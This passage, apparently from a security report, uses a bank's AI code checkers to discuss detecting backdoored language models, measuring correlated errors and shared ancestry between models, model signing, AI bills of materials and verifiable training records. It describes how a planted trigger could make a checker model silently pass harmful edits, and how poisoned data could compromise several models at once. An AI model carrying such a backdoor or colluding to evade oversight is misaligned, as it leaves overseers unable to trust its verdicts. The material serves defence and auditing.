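The bank has its own problem with step 4. To find triggers that cause a fixed response, the scanner asks simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and checks whether adding a candidate trigger makes the answers alike. But C's planted answer would be "no concern", which is also its normal answer to a harmless edit. To detect the trigger, the bank would have to show C edits that it knows to be harmful, add each candidate in turn, and see whether C stops flagging them. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that defenders could design other tests for this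 step, but did not try one for a checker.

### Detection by comparison

A defender can also wait for the trigger to arrive and try to detect the model defecting at that moment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats this as a different problem from finding the trigger. Detection at that moment would be enough for the bank, because its software could hold the action whenever C's internal activity looked wrong, regardless of C's verdict.

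The simplest detectors of this kind look for one direction in a model's internal activity that separates defection from normal behaviour. The same analysis cites a test on deliberately backdoored models in which such detectors almost always scored a defecting case above a normal one, but it cautions that the result may not hold for other models or for an attacker who trains against a known detector. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) partly supports that caution. On a model with a different backdoor, similar detectors could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones but could not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it.

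Their own method starts from the base model that a developer fine-tuned to make the suspect model. For each layer they use, they subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base

The method then finds the main directions of ΔW, which tend to correspond to what the fine-tuning added. While the model runs, the method measures how strongly the model's activity points along those directions and flags anything outside the range seen in ordinary conversations. In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged between 93% and 100% of responses to triggered prompts. It flagged 67% in the ninth, where the trigger words were probably too common in ordinary conversations. False alarms stayed below 1%.

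If C checks 5,000 actions a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% would leave the engineer with 50 held actions a day. That may be tolerable, but when Boisvert and colleagues tried a method of this kind on agents, it flagged nearly every harmless task. The bank would have to measure the rate on its own traffic.

Detection is much weaker without the base model's weights. Zhong and Raghunathan tried the method with only the suspect model's weights on five backdoored models that the full method had handled almost perfectly. It caught every triggered response in two of them, but only 43% to 45% in two others and 7% in the last. The false-alarm rate was about 10%, so the method did no better than chance on the last model.

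The base model's weights may be hard to get. Someone who downloads a model usually can't compare it with the original weights, according to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026). Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, note that model-sharing sites let developers name a base model but don't require it, and can't verify what developers enter.

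Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, need a clean model, but it doesn't have to be the suspect model's exact base model. They train the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If the trigger isn't among those prompts, the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The two models should then differ most on prompts that involve the trigger.

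The method also reacts to prompts that resemble the trigger, so an auditor can get a hint of the trigger without finding it. One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts, the group about Harry Potter in general stood out most, although the topic alone was not the trigger. The researchers had included a few groups close to the triggers, which an ordinary collection might lack. When they trained this model to suppress the signal, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, but they tried this on only one backdoor.

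A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no similar prompts, so this method is unlikely to lead an auditor to it. Microsoft's scanner has roughly the opposite strengths. Haselhorst and colleagues tried its memory-extraction step on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence of memorised examples. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, and the trigger depended on a prompt's meaning. Either could explain the result. The bank would benefit from using both methods.

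With the right set-up, a small clean model can also help to check a large one. Many AI services already use a small "draft" model to save time. The draft proposes the next few tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects each one. Wen and colleagues record how often it accepts. If p and q are the two models' probabilities for the next token, the acceptance rate is:

α = 1 − TV(p, q)

TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the models agree completely to 1 when they have nothing in common. A trigger changes the large model's probabilities from p_clean to p_trig, but a clean draft doesn't follow. By the triangle inequality, the acceptance rate then falls by at least:

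TV(p_clean, p_trig) − 2 TV(p_clean, q)

If the models normally differ by 0.2 and the trigger shifts the large model by 0.9, the rate falls by at least 0.5, from 0.8 to 0.3 or less. If they normally differ by 0.45 and the shift is the same, the formula doesn't guarantee any fall. A draft model that is too weak to predict the large model is therefore a poor reference. Wen and colleagues report strong detection of four kinds of backdoor in large models of up to 32 billion parameters, using draft models of 1 to 8 billion.

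The bank probably couldn't use C as the draft model, because the draft in these experiments came from the same family as the large model, and the bank wants C to have a different ancestry from A. The bank would need a fourth model, and either control of the software that runs A or the vendor's help.

| Method | What the defender needs | Backdoored models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | 47, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters | Caught 36 of 41 with a fixed response and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code |
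| Zhong and Raghunathan | The weights of the model and its base | Versions of Llama 2 7B | Flagged 93–100% of triggered responses in eight of nine set-ups |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | The model's weights and a clean model | Eight, with 7 to 9 billion parameters | Ranked prompts related to the trigger well above chance in all eight |
| Wen and colleagues | A clean draft model and the acceptance record | Models with 3 to 32 billion parameters | Strong detection across four kinds of backdoor |

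Apart from Microsoft's scanner, every method in the table depends on a second model that the attacker hasn't tampered with. If the attacker tampered with C's base model, subtracting the base from C would remove the evidence, because both models contain it. If the supposedly clean model used for comparison contains the same backdoor, both models will react to the trigger and the difference may disappear. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a poisoned draft model can similarly shrink the signal or even reverse it, and they suggest treating an unusually high acceptance rate as suspicious too. A common-mode compromise can therefore disable some of the tools for finding it, as well as the checkers.

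### What would justify trusting C

C's low capability is still a reason to trust it, because it makes C unlikely to scheme on its own. To trust that an attacker hasn't tampered with C, the bank also needs to know where C came from and to have inspected it.

To know C's origin, the bank must know who trained it, which weights they started from and who has been able to change it since. The bank can then judge whether A or B shares any of that history. It also learns which base model to use for comparison, and whether that model is likely to be clean.

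The inspection should combine methods that miss different things, and test C on harmful edits it should catch. Once C has passed, the bank should freeze it, and could keep monitoring its internal activity while it works.

Suppose the bank initially thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody has tampered with C. Learning that C is weak leaves that estimate at about 1%. A clean result from a scan that catches 88% of backdoors would lower it to about 0.12%. If the attacker used a kind of backdoor that the scan catches only 30% of the time, the same result would lower it only to 0.7%. Haselhorst and colleagues say that a clean result from their method is "not a proof of absence", and the same is true of the other methods.

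If the bank can't do everything at once, it should establish C's origin first. Knowing the origin could lower the 1% before any scan, and the bank needs to know it to tell which model would make a clean comparison.

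## Measuring how independent two models are

The bank bought A and B from different vendors so that they would not fail together, and it would like to measure whether that worked. People who call two models "independent" may have any of three questions in mind:

- Do the models make the same mistakes?
- Do they share ancestry, meaning that some of their weights come from the same earlier model?
- Could one attacker have reached both?

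Researchers can measure two models' shared mistakes fairly well, and their shared ancestry very well when they have the weights, but neither measurement shows whether one attacker could tamper with both models.

### Whether they make the same mistakes

Counting how often two models agree is a poor test of their independence, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They used two public leaderboards. One, from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, had results for 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, had results for 71 models on 14,042 questions.

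Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same answer a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance. Every pair on the leaderboard matched more often than they would by chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

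That chance baseline is a little too low because it assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be picked. Many multiple-choice questions include one wrong option that looks right. On a test of Colombian law, models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a fairer baseline. It estimates from all the other models how likely each wrong answer is to be picked, and counts only the agreement beyond that.

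Kim and colleagues also found which features of a pair of models predict matching errors. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of matching errors, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, whereas errors matched about 13.5 points more often when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. So using models from different developers does less to prevent matching errors when both models are very good, as A and B are.

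Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, a model from the company Writer, stood out by giving the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. The matching answers suggest a common ancestor but don't prove one.

For the bank, the more useful number is how often two models miss the same harmful edit. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure of similarity called CAPA, which works for yes-or-no verdicts as well as multiple choice:

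κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with these accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. A κ of 0 means that they agree no more than that, and a κ of 1 means that they always agree. (The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer.)

Suppose the bank's engineers write 200 harmful edits and have both A and B judge them. Each model misses 20, including 11 that both miss. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss only about two of the same edits. The models agree on 182 edits, the 11 that both miss and the 171 that both catch, so observed agreement is 0.91. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. κ is therefore (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. With this much overlap, B would overlook many of the bugs that A introduces by mistake, because the two models tend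 to overlook the same things.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions didn't seem to explain much of this. The comparison covered only multiple-choice questions.

They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a larger, more accurate Llama model as right 67% of the time. If B resembles A, B may be too lenient with A's work even if nobody has tampered with either.

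Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses, which is much closer to B's job than an exam is. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using different providers hardly helped. In a wider comparison of six leading judges, errors correlated at 0.42 between providers and at 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

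The errors of a leading judge and a small open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07, which favors C. Two leading judges that are each wrong 8% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56, would both be wrong on about 4.8% of cases. If a small judge that is wrong 34% of the time replaced one of them and the correlation fell to 0.07, both would be wrong on only about 3.6%, even though the small judge makes about four times as many errors as the one it replaced. The bank's engineer would, however, have to deal with the small judge's false alarms.

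A correlation between two models also can't show how often three or more fail together. Imagine testing three models on four harmful edits:

- In one test, all three models miss the first edit, and each of the other edits gets past a different single model.
- In another test, all three models catch the first edit, and each of the other edits gets past a different pair.

In both tests, every model misses two edits and every pair shares one miss, so the correlations are identical. But all three models miss the same edit once in one test and never in the other. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that this difference matters in practice. All 67 models in the study, from 21 providers, failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted. That is only 17 problems, so the true rate could be from 3%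 to 8%. If the bank adds another checker, it should count the edits that all the models miss.

The results also depend heavily on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model correlated at 0.74 on 568 forecasting questions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 other tasks. The two studies measured error differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But the gap is so wide that the bank can't rely on a published figure for A and B and has to test them on harmful edits to payment software.

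### Whether they share ancestry

Similar mistakes often don't reveal a common ancestor. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from Qwen that differed only in the random seed, and the judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39. The errors of three leading models from three separate companies correlated more strongly, at 0.56.

Another option is to read what developers say about their models, but many say nothing. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) repeats the usual figure that over 60% of models on Hugging Face document no parent, which it takes from earlier work on mapping the site's models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), part of that earlier work, makes the slightly different claim that over 60% have no model card, the page on which a developer describes a model.

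Other counts also show that many models' origins are undocumented. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) covers more than 800,000 models and finds that about 60% have no card or one with no useful information about the model's origins. It estimates that fewer than half of the remaining cards name the direct parent, which would be about one model in five overall. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) audits 1.9 million models and finds that 29.6% have a tag naming a base model and 7.1% have a tag naming training datasets. Developers trained some of the untagged models from scratch, so 70% would overstate the share with an unnamed parent. Still, a vendor that starts from a model downloaded from Hugging Face may not know what that model descends from.

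The weights are much better evidence of whether two models are independent than the model card. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models grew from independent random initialisations, meaning that each developer began with its own random weights. The test relies on the fact that reordering the thousands of hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Random initialisation makes every order equally likely, and the usual training methods treat all units alike, so every order remains equally likely after training.

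1. Make 99 copies of A, each with its hidden units in a different random order.
2. Measure how similar B's weights are to those of the real A and to those of each copy.
3. Rank the 100 results.

If A and B are unrelated, nothing about B distinguishes the real A from its copies, so the real A is equally likely to land at any rank. The chance that it ranks first is 1 in 100. This is the p-value, the probability that an unrelated pair would produce a result this extreme. If B is a fine-tuned version of A, its units are still in A's order, and the real A ranks first by a wide margin. The p-value is exact whatever data the developers used, because it comes from counting ranks and not from assumptions about what weights usually look like.

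A faster version pairs each unit in A with the most similar unit in B and checks whether the paired units appear in the same order in both models. It needs no copies and gives far smaller p-values. Zhu and colleagues tested it on all 210 pairs of models from a set of 21 with the same architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, including some in which one model had been trained on another 750 billion tokens.

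A tiny p-value is therefore very strong evidence of shared ancestry. A large p-value is weaker evidence of separate ancestry, because a vendor could hide a model's origin by rearranging its units after fine-tuning. The exact test also can't compare models with different architectures.

For those cases, Zhu and colleagues built a second test. It matches the units of the two models twice, each time using a different kind of internal activity, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Any rearrangement of the units should affect both kinds of activity in the same way. The test has no mathematical guarantee, but on the 141 unrelated pairs its outputs were distributed much like real p-values. On related pairs the outputs were close to zero, even after the researchers replaced a layer and retrained it from scratch.

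Here, "independent" means only that two models' starting weights were independent. The models may have trained on identical data, or one may have learned from the other's outputs. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same dataset, with different starting weights and a different order of examples, and the tests correctly showed no shared ancestry.

The bank doesn't have the weights of A or B, so it would need both vendors to let an auditor run the test. Suppose they agree and the p-value is 0.4. That result is unremarkable for an unrelated pair, so the auditor has found no sign of a shared ancestor. It doesn't mean there is a 40% chance that the models are unrelated.

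### When only the outputs are available

If the vendors refuse, the bank can still send B text and read what comes back. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a test for this situation, based on the fact that language models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. (A palimpsest is a parchment on which traces of older writing survive under the new.)

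To find out whether B descends from A, the tester gets samples of A's training text from A's developer, along with the point in training at which each one appeared. The tester measures the probability that B assigns to each sample and checks whether later samples tend to get higher probabilities. Developers normally shuffle their training text, so the order is random and an unrelated model's probabilities should not depend on it. The p-value is also exact for this test.

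The correlation is weak, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs about 100,000 tokens of text for models derived from the Pythia family and 5 million for those derived from OLMo. With that much text, the p-value was around one in a hundred million or smaller for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. The test still worked when the model returned only text and the researchers had to estimate the probabilities. It also revealed that a Pythia model many researchers use was trained on a different version of the dataset from the one in its documentation.

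The main obstacle is that the tester needs the order of the training data, which few companies would hand over. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order for only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. If A and B both descend from a third model, the tester needs the order of that model's training data.

Other tests try to work without the training order. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text replies from the suspect model, but it requires token probabilities from the suspected ancestor and assumes that the provider hasn't adapted the suspect to evade the test. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) reports on a cheaper test that compares the token counts commercial services return with each reply. It worked perfectly on the models used to develop it. On new models, it could assess only half of the pairs, and its detection rate among those was 50%. A bank that buys a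 lineage test should ask how well the test performed on models its makers hadn't seen.

### Lineage tools from 2026

Two newer methods make weight comparison more practical. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, compares a small sample of a model's weights with samples from 37 well-known base models. For a typical 7-billion-parameter model, it reads about 100 to 300 megabytes out of 15 gigabytes. The process takes about two minutes. In a trial on real models with documented parents, it identified the right parent for all 13 that it scored and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. It can also estimate how much each model contributed to a merged model, which a developer makes by averaging the weights of several others. For one merge of three models, its estimates were within 0.011 of the published proportions.

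Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error such a tool can make, so modelDNA reports a match only when its estimated probability is at least 0.9, and calls anything from 0.5 to 0.9 inconclusive. The bank, however, loses more by treating related models as separate, so it should count an inconclusive result as a possible relationship. The tool also reported "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, which its developer had made by enlarging an existing model from 32 layers to 48, so the bank should be careful with that result too. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that suits the bank's purpose better, because it returns a list of possible ancestors and limits the chance that a true one is missing.

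Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, concentrate on disguised models. In each block of a model, one matrix of weights, W_in, leads into the hidden units and another, W_out, leads out of them. Their method multiplies the two:

M = W_out W_in

If someone reorders the hidden units with a permutation P to disguise a model, the matrices become P W_in and W_out Pᵀ. Their product is W_out PᵀP W_in, which is M again because PᵀP is the identity. The method then subtracts a component that all trained models of this kind tend to have, and compares what remains. Two close relatives of Llama 2 scored above 0.99 and a more heavily retrained one scored 0.336, while seven unrelated models with the same architecture all scored below 0.001.

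| Test | What the tester needs | Relationships it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact test | Both models' weights and a shared architecture | Rearranged copies; distillation |
| Zhu and colleagues, robust test | Both models' weights | Distillation |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Access to one model and the other's training order | Some small models that fine-tuning had badly degraded |
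| Bin Adil and Aamir | The model's weights and a list of candidate ancestors | Ancestors not on the list; changed layer counts; distillation |
| Thakur and Khoury | Both models' weights, with the same depth and width | Distillation |

If B's vendor had trained B from fresh weights on A's outputs, every weight test in the table could correctly show separate ancestry, even though B might have picked up some planted behaviour from A.

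### Whether one attacker could have reached both

The bank now knows that A and B share more mistakes than chance would explain (κ = 0.5) and that the ancestry test found nothing (p = 0.4). Suppose it also learns that both vendors trained on the same public collection of code. Two quite different histories would fit these findings.

In one scenario, nobody has tampered with the collection, and models A and B miss the same edits because both are capable and learned from similar code.

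In the other history, an attacker added a few hundred poisoned documents to the collection before the vendors copied it. A learned to insert a harmful change when a trigger appears, and B learned to pass that change. The engineers' 200 test edits don't contain the trigger, so A and B still miss 20 each, with 11 in common, and κ is still 0.5. The two vendors still began with separate random weights, so the ancestry test gives the same result as before. The bank would see the same numbers in both histories, so no threshold could distinguish them.

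A κ of zero wouldn't rule out a shared trigger either, and separate ancestry wouldn't rule one out. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models separately on the same dataset. If an attacker had planted a document in that dataset, it would have been available to both models, and the tests would still have correctly classified them as independent.

High similarity is equally poor evidence of tampering. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 are strongly correlated. Hossain and colleagues suggest this is because models of similar ability share errors, though they say their experiment doesn't identify the cause. If two vendors fine-tuned the same clean download, the ancestry test would give their models a very small p-value even if neither had been tampered with.

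A positive ancestry test shows that the two models share a base model, which an attacker could have used to reach both. The test can't show whether anyone did. A negative result, if the bank trusts it, rules out only that route. The attacker could still have used common training data, a common teacher, the same software or supplier, or two separate break-ins.

Testing can occasionally show more than this. If a scan of C finds a trigger, the bank should add the same trigger to harmful edits that B normally flags. If B then misses them too, coincidence is very unlikely, and the bank has found a common-mode compromise. If B still flags them, the bank has learned only that this trigger doesn't work on B, since an attacker could have given each model a different trigger and put both in the same edit. To rule out more than one trigger at a time, the bank needs to know what went into each model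 and who handled it.

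## What signatures, inventories and training records can prove

A vendor can document a model's history by signing the finished files, listing the data, models and software that went into them, or keeping records of the training itself. Records that go further back can expose earlier tampering, but they cost more to make, and vendors are less willing to share them.

### Signing the finished model

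Suppose an attacker breaks into the website where the bank downloads C and replaces the weights with a tampered copy. If the vendor has signed C, the bank can detect the swap.

Signing relies on hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. But a hash alone shows only that a file hasn't changed since somebody recorded the hash. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that it can't show the file was ever the right one. A signature adds the identity of whoever vouched for the file.

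The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes a standard for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. For a vendor that also uses a public log, the process has five steps.

1. The vendor hashes every file in the release, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens).
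2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It records the signature in a public log.
5. Before loading C, the bank hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature against the vendor's identity.

If everything matches, the bank has the files that the vendor signed. Nobody can have altered them on the website, on the network or in the bank's own storage.

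A signature check covers only what is in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign the weights but not the templates and settings that go with them. An attacker can then change how the model behaves without touching a signed file. Signing the whole release, and checking all of it before each use, prevents that attack.

A company may also compress a model to run it more cheaply, which changes the weight files and invalidates the original signature. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends that whoever compresses a model should sign the result. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls the problem with compressed models a "verifiability gap".

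Hashing a model like C takes little time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Such delays would be a nuisance for a company that constantly reloads much larger models, so Gan and Ghodsi built a system that hashes models on the graphics chips where they run, which was up to 269 times faster.

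### Why a poisoned model can have a valid signature

The bank can't tell from a signature what happened to the model before the vendor signed it. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the company signs its models just before publishing them. If somebody had poisoned the training data a year earlier, the signature would still pass the bank's check.

Conventional software has the same weakness. In an attack discovered in 2020, hackers inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' network-management software while the company was building it. SolarWinds then signed the finished product as usual, and thousands of customers installed it.

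The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that a vendor sign a model when training ends and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with it between the two. (Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models.) Any difference between the two sets of hashes would then need an explanation. But a backdoor introduced during training would be in the model at both signings, so comparing the hashes would not reveal it.

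The bank also has to consider who can get a model signed. Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a package registry gives software released with a stolen access token the same signature as a genuine release. A thief who copies a vendor's private key could likewise sign a tampered C.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to reduce this risk. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, issues a certificate tied to a person or program. The certificate expires soon after it has signed one model, so there is no permanent key to steal. Each signature also goes into the public log, where the company can notice one it didn't authorise. If somebody watches the log, this helps against an insider who signs a model in secret, but it helps much less against the person whose job is to sign releases, because one more signature from that person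 looks normal.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Google and the data-science site Kaggle have prototyped automatic signing for uploaded models, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). IBM supports signatures for its Granite models but labels the feature experimental. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that many model repositories still offer limited cryptographic assurance about where a model came from.

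A signature is useless if nobody checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that operators still have to set up the check by hand when they download a model to run, although Red Hat ships a tool that can do it automatically.

The bank can check C in this way, but not A or B if they run on their vendors' servers. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that has not become a standard, Sharif notes that no production system signs each reply to show which model version produced it. For now, the bank has to trust the vendors to say which versions of A and B it is using.

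### Listing the ingredients

A signed manifest identifies C's files but doesn't show what C's developer made them from. An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the models, datasets and software behind an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies already use to find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of 50 elements, grouped into seven clusters, that such an inventory should contain. The French cybersecurity agency's announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (ANSSI, 2026), presents the list as a guide to what buyers can reasonably expect. Several of the elements could help the bank find a shared dependency.

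| Cluster | What it records | What the bank could learn by comparing A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Who wrote the inventory, when and with which tool | Whether the inventories are current and who vouches for them |
| System-level properties | Components, data flows and outside services | Services that several systems rely on |
| Models | Producers, hashes, training methods and lineage | A common base model or teacher |
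| Datasets | Sources, hashes, processing and labelling | A common dataset or data contractor |
| Infrastructure | Software and hardware needed to run the system | Common libraries or chips |
| Security properties | Controls, certifications and known vulnerabilities | Weaknesses that several systems have |
| Key performance indicators | Security tests, uptime and speed | Very little about shared dependencies |

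Suppose the inventories of A and B list the same public collection of code, and those of B and C list the same base model. The bank would add both items to its list of things an attacker could compromise. Tampering with the code collection might affect A and B, and tampering with the base model would affect B and C, so an attacker who did both could reach all three. If the inventories also showed that one contractor had labelled data for every vendor, compromising that contractor might be enough to reach all three.

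The comparison takes some judgement. Two vendors may download the same web pages but filter them differently, so their datasets will have different hashes even if both contain the poisoned page. The names may not match either, because people abbreviate them. The bank would need to compare the original sources as well as the finished datasets.

*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, criticises the G7 list. The G7 calls the elements "minimum" but also says that they are not mandatory, so the list sets no actual minimum requirement. Some elements, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two vendors could fill them in quite differently.

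They also raise a more serious problem for the bank. Many of the largest AI developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so the most useful fields will often be empty for the most widely used models. They propose keeping the fields anyway and having vendors declare what is missing. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, similarly recommends that the author of any software inventory state whether missing information is unknown or withheld, though it adds no elements specific to AI. The bank should treat a withheld field as a possible shared dependency.

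Even a complete inventory could be wrong. The author's signature shows who wrote it and that nobody has changed it since, but CISA treats the inventory's accuracy as a separate matter. Similarly, Sharif notes that the two most common inventory formats can record a model's lineage but can't verify it cryptographically. A weight-based lineage test could check the lineage recorded for C. The G7 list also has no element for the people who could change each model, so an administrator with access to all three would not appear in it.

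If a vendor refuses to hand over an inventory, its contract could still require it to track its components internally and answer queries about them, as Friedman and Leiserson suggest. The bank's own business has a precedent in the payment card industry's security standard, which already requires an inventory of third-party components in custom software. Alternatively, all three vendors could show their inventories to an auditor, who would tell the bank only what the inventories have in common.

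### Keeping records during training

An inventory lists components but doesn't show how they were combined. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that an inventory doesn't record which session introduced a change, which tools were in use or whether a person reviewed it. A vendor that wants to document this has to start before training begins.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping training data in storage that nobody can overwrite, such as write-once drives, and hashing it regularly to confirm that nothing has changed. The vendor would record the web address and collection time of every document, and every filter it applied. It would also record which model wrote any AI-generated text, since a tampered model can pass hidden traits to a model trained on its output.

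Such a store can expose someone who alters the data after collection, but not poison that was already on a web page when the vendor collected it. A filter might miss that poison too. Banerjee and Aarne give an example in which a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text. If 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each are enough to plant a backdoor, the attacker needs to get about 287,000 tokens past the filter, and so would have to publish about 287 million. For a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, that is still only 0.00029% of the data.

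The store becomes more useful once somebody finds the poison, because every vendor that kept one can look up whether it collected the page and which models it trained on that page. A vendor can also use a Merkle tree to prove that a document was in its data without revealing the rest. To build the tree, the vendor hashes each document, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. It publishes that final hash before training. To prove later that a document was in a set of n, it reveals about log₂ n other hashes, or about 30 for a billion documents. The bank combines these with the document's own hash and checks whether the result matches the published hash.

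The vendor can document the training in a similar way, by saving checkpoints (copies of the weights at intervals) and signing each one. Suppose that record t contains the hash of the previous record, the current weights and the data used since then:

rₜ = H(rₜ₋₁, weightsₜ, dataₜ)

Changing an old record then changes its hash, and therefore every later record. If the vendor publishes the hashes as it creates them, nobody can rewrite the history afterwards without being noticed. Sharif proposes such a chain, running from the training data to the model's replies.

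Gan and Ghodsi's system can also sign each layer of a model separately. If C's vendor claimed to have fine-tuned only the last few layers of a known base model, an auditor could use these signatures to confirm that the other layers were unchanged.

A dishonest vendor, or an insider who controls the records, can still enter false information from the start. To rule this out, someone has to check that training on the recorded data produces the recorded weights.

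### Repeating the training

The obvious way to check a training record is to repeat the training and compare the results, but this is difficult because the same code and data can produce slightly different weights each time.

Some of the variation comes from deliberate randomness, such as shuffling the data. The vendor can record the random seeds, which fix those choices. The rest comes from rounding. A computer that stores numbers to about seven digits calculates (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 as 0, because rounding the first sum drops the 1. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. Graphics chips add up thousands of numbers at once, and the order can vary between runs or between types of chip. The differences are tiny at first, but each training step builds on the last, so they can grow.

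An auditor therefore can't just compare hashes, because a difference in one digit of the weights changes the whole hash. The auditor could accept weights that are close enough, but an attacker might then hide a small change within the tolerance.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh found a way round this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The trainer used higher precision than necessary, rounded the intermediate results, and recorded how it had rounded the borderline cases. An auditor who followed that record got exactly the same weights on three types of NVIDIA chip. The largest model they tried was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, which is much smaller than most models a bank would use even as a weak checker.

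Storage is the other obstacle. Banerjee and Aarne say that a full record might include the weights, gradients and other internal values at every training step, and they expect this to create major bottlenecks. They give no figures, but a rough calculation shows the scale. The weights and the values that guide the next step commonly take about 12 bytes per parameter, or 84 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. Saving them at each of 100,000 steps would take 8.4 petabytes, while saving them at every thousandth step would take 8.4 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary drives.

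The second option divides the run into 100 segments. An auditor can start from any saved point, repeat the next thousand steps and see whether the result matches the next saved point. Checking ten random segments takes a tenth of the computation of the original training. But if the attacker tampered with only one segment, the auditor has a 10% chance of choosing it. To be certain, the auditor has to repeat the whole run, which is practical for a small model like C but probably not for A.

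Because the repetition uses the recorded data, it can expose swapped weights and unrecorded training examples, but not a poisoned web page.

### Mathematical proofs and secure chips

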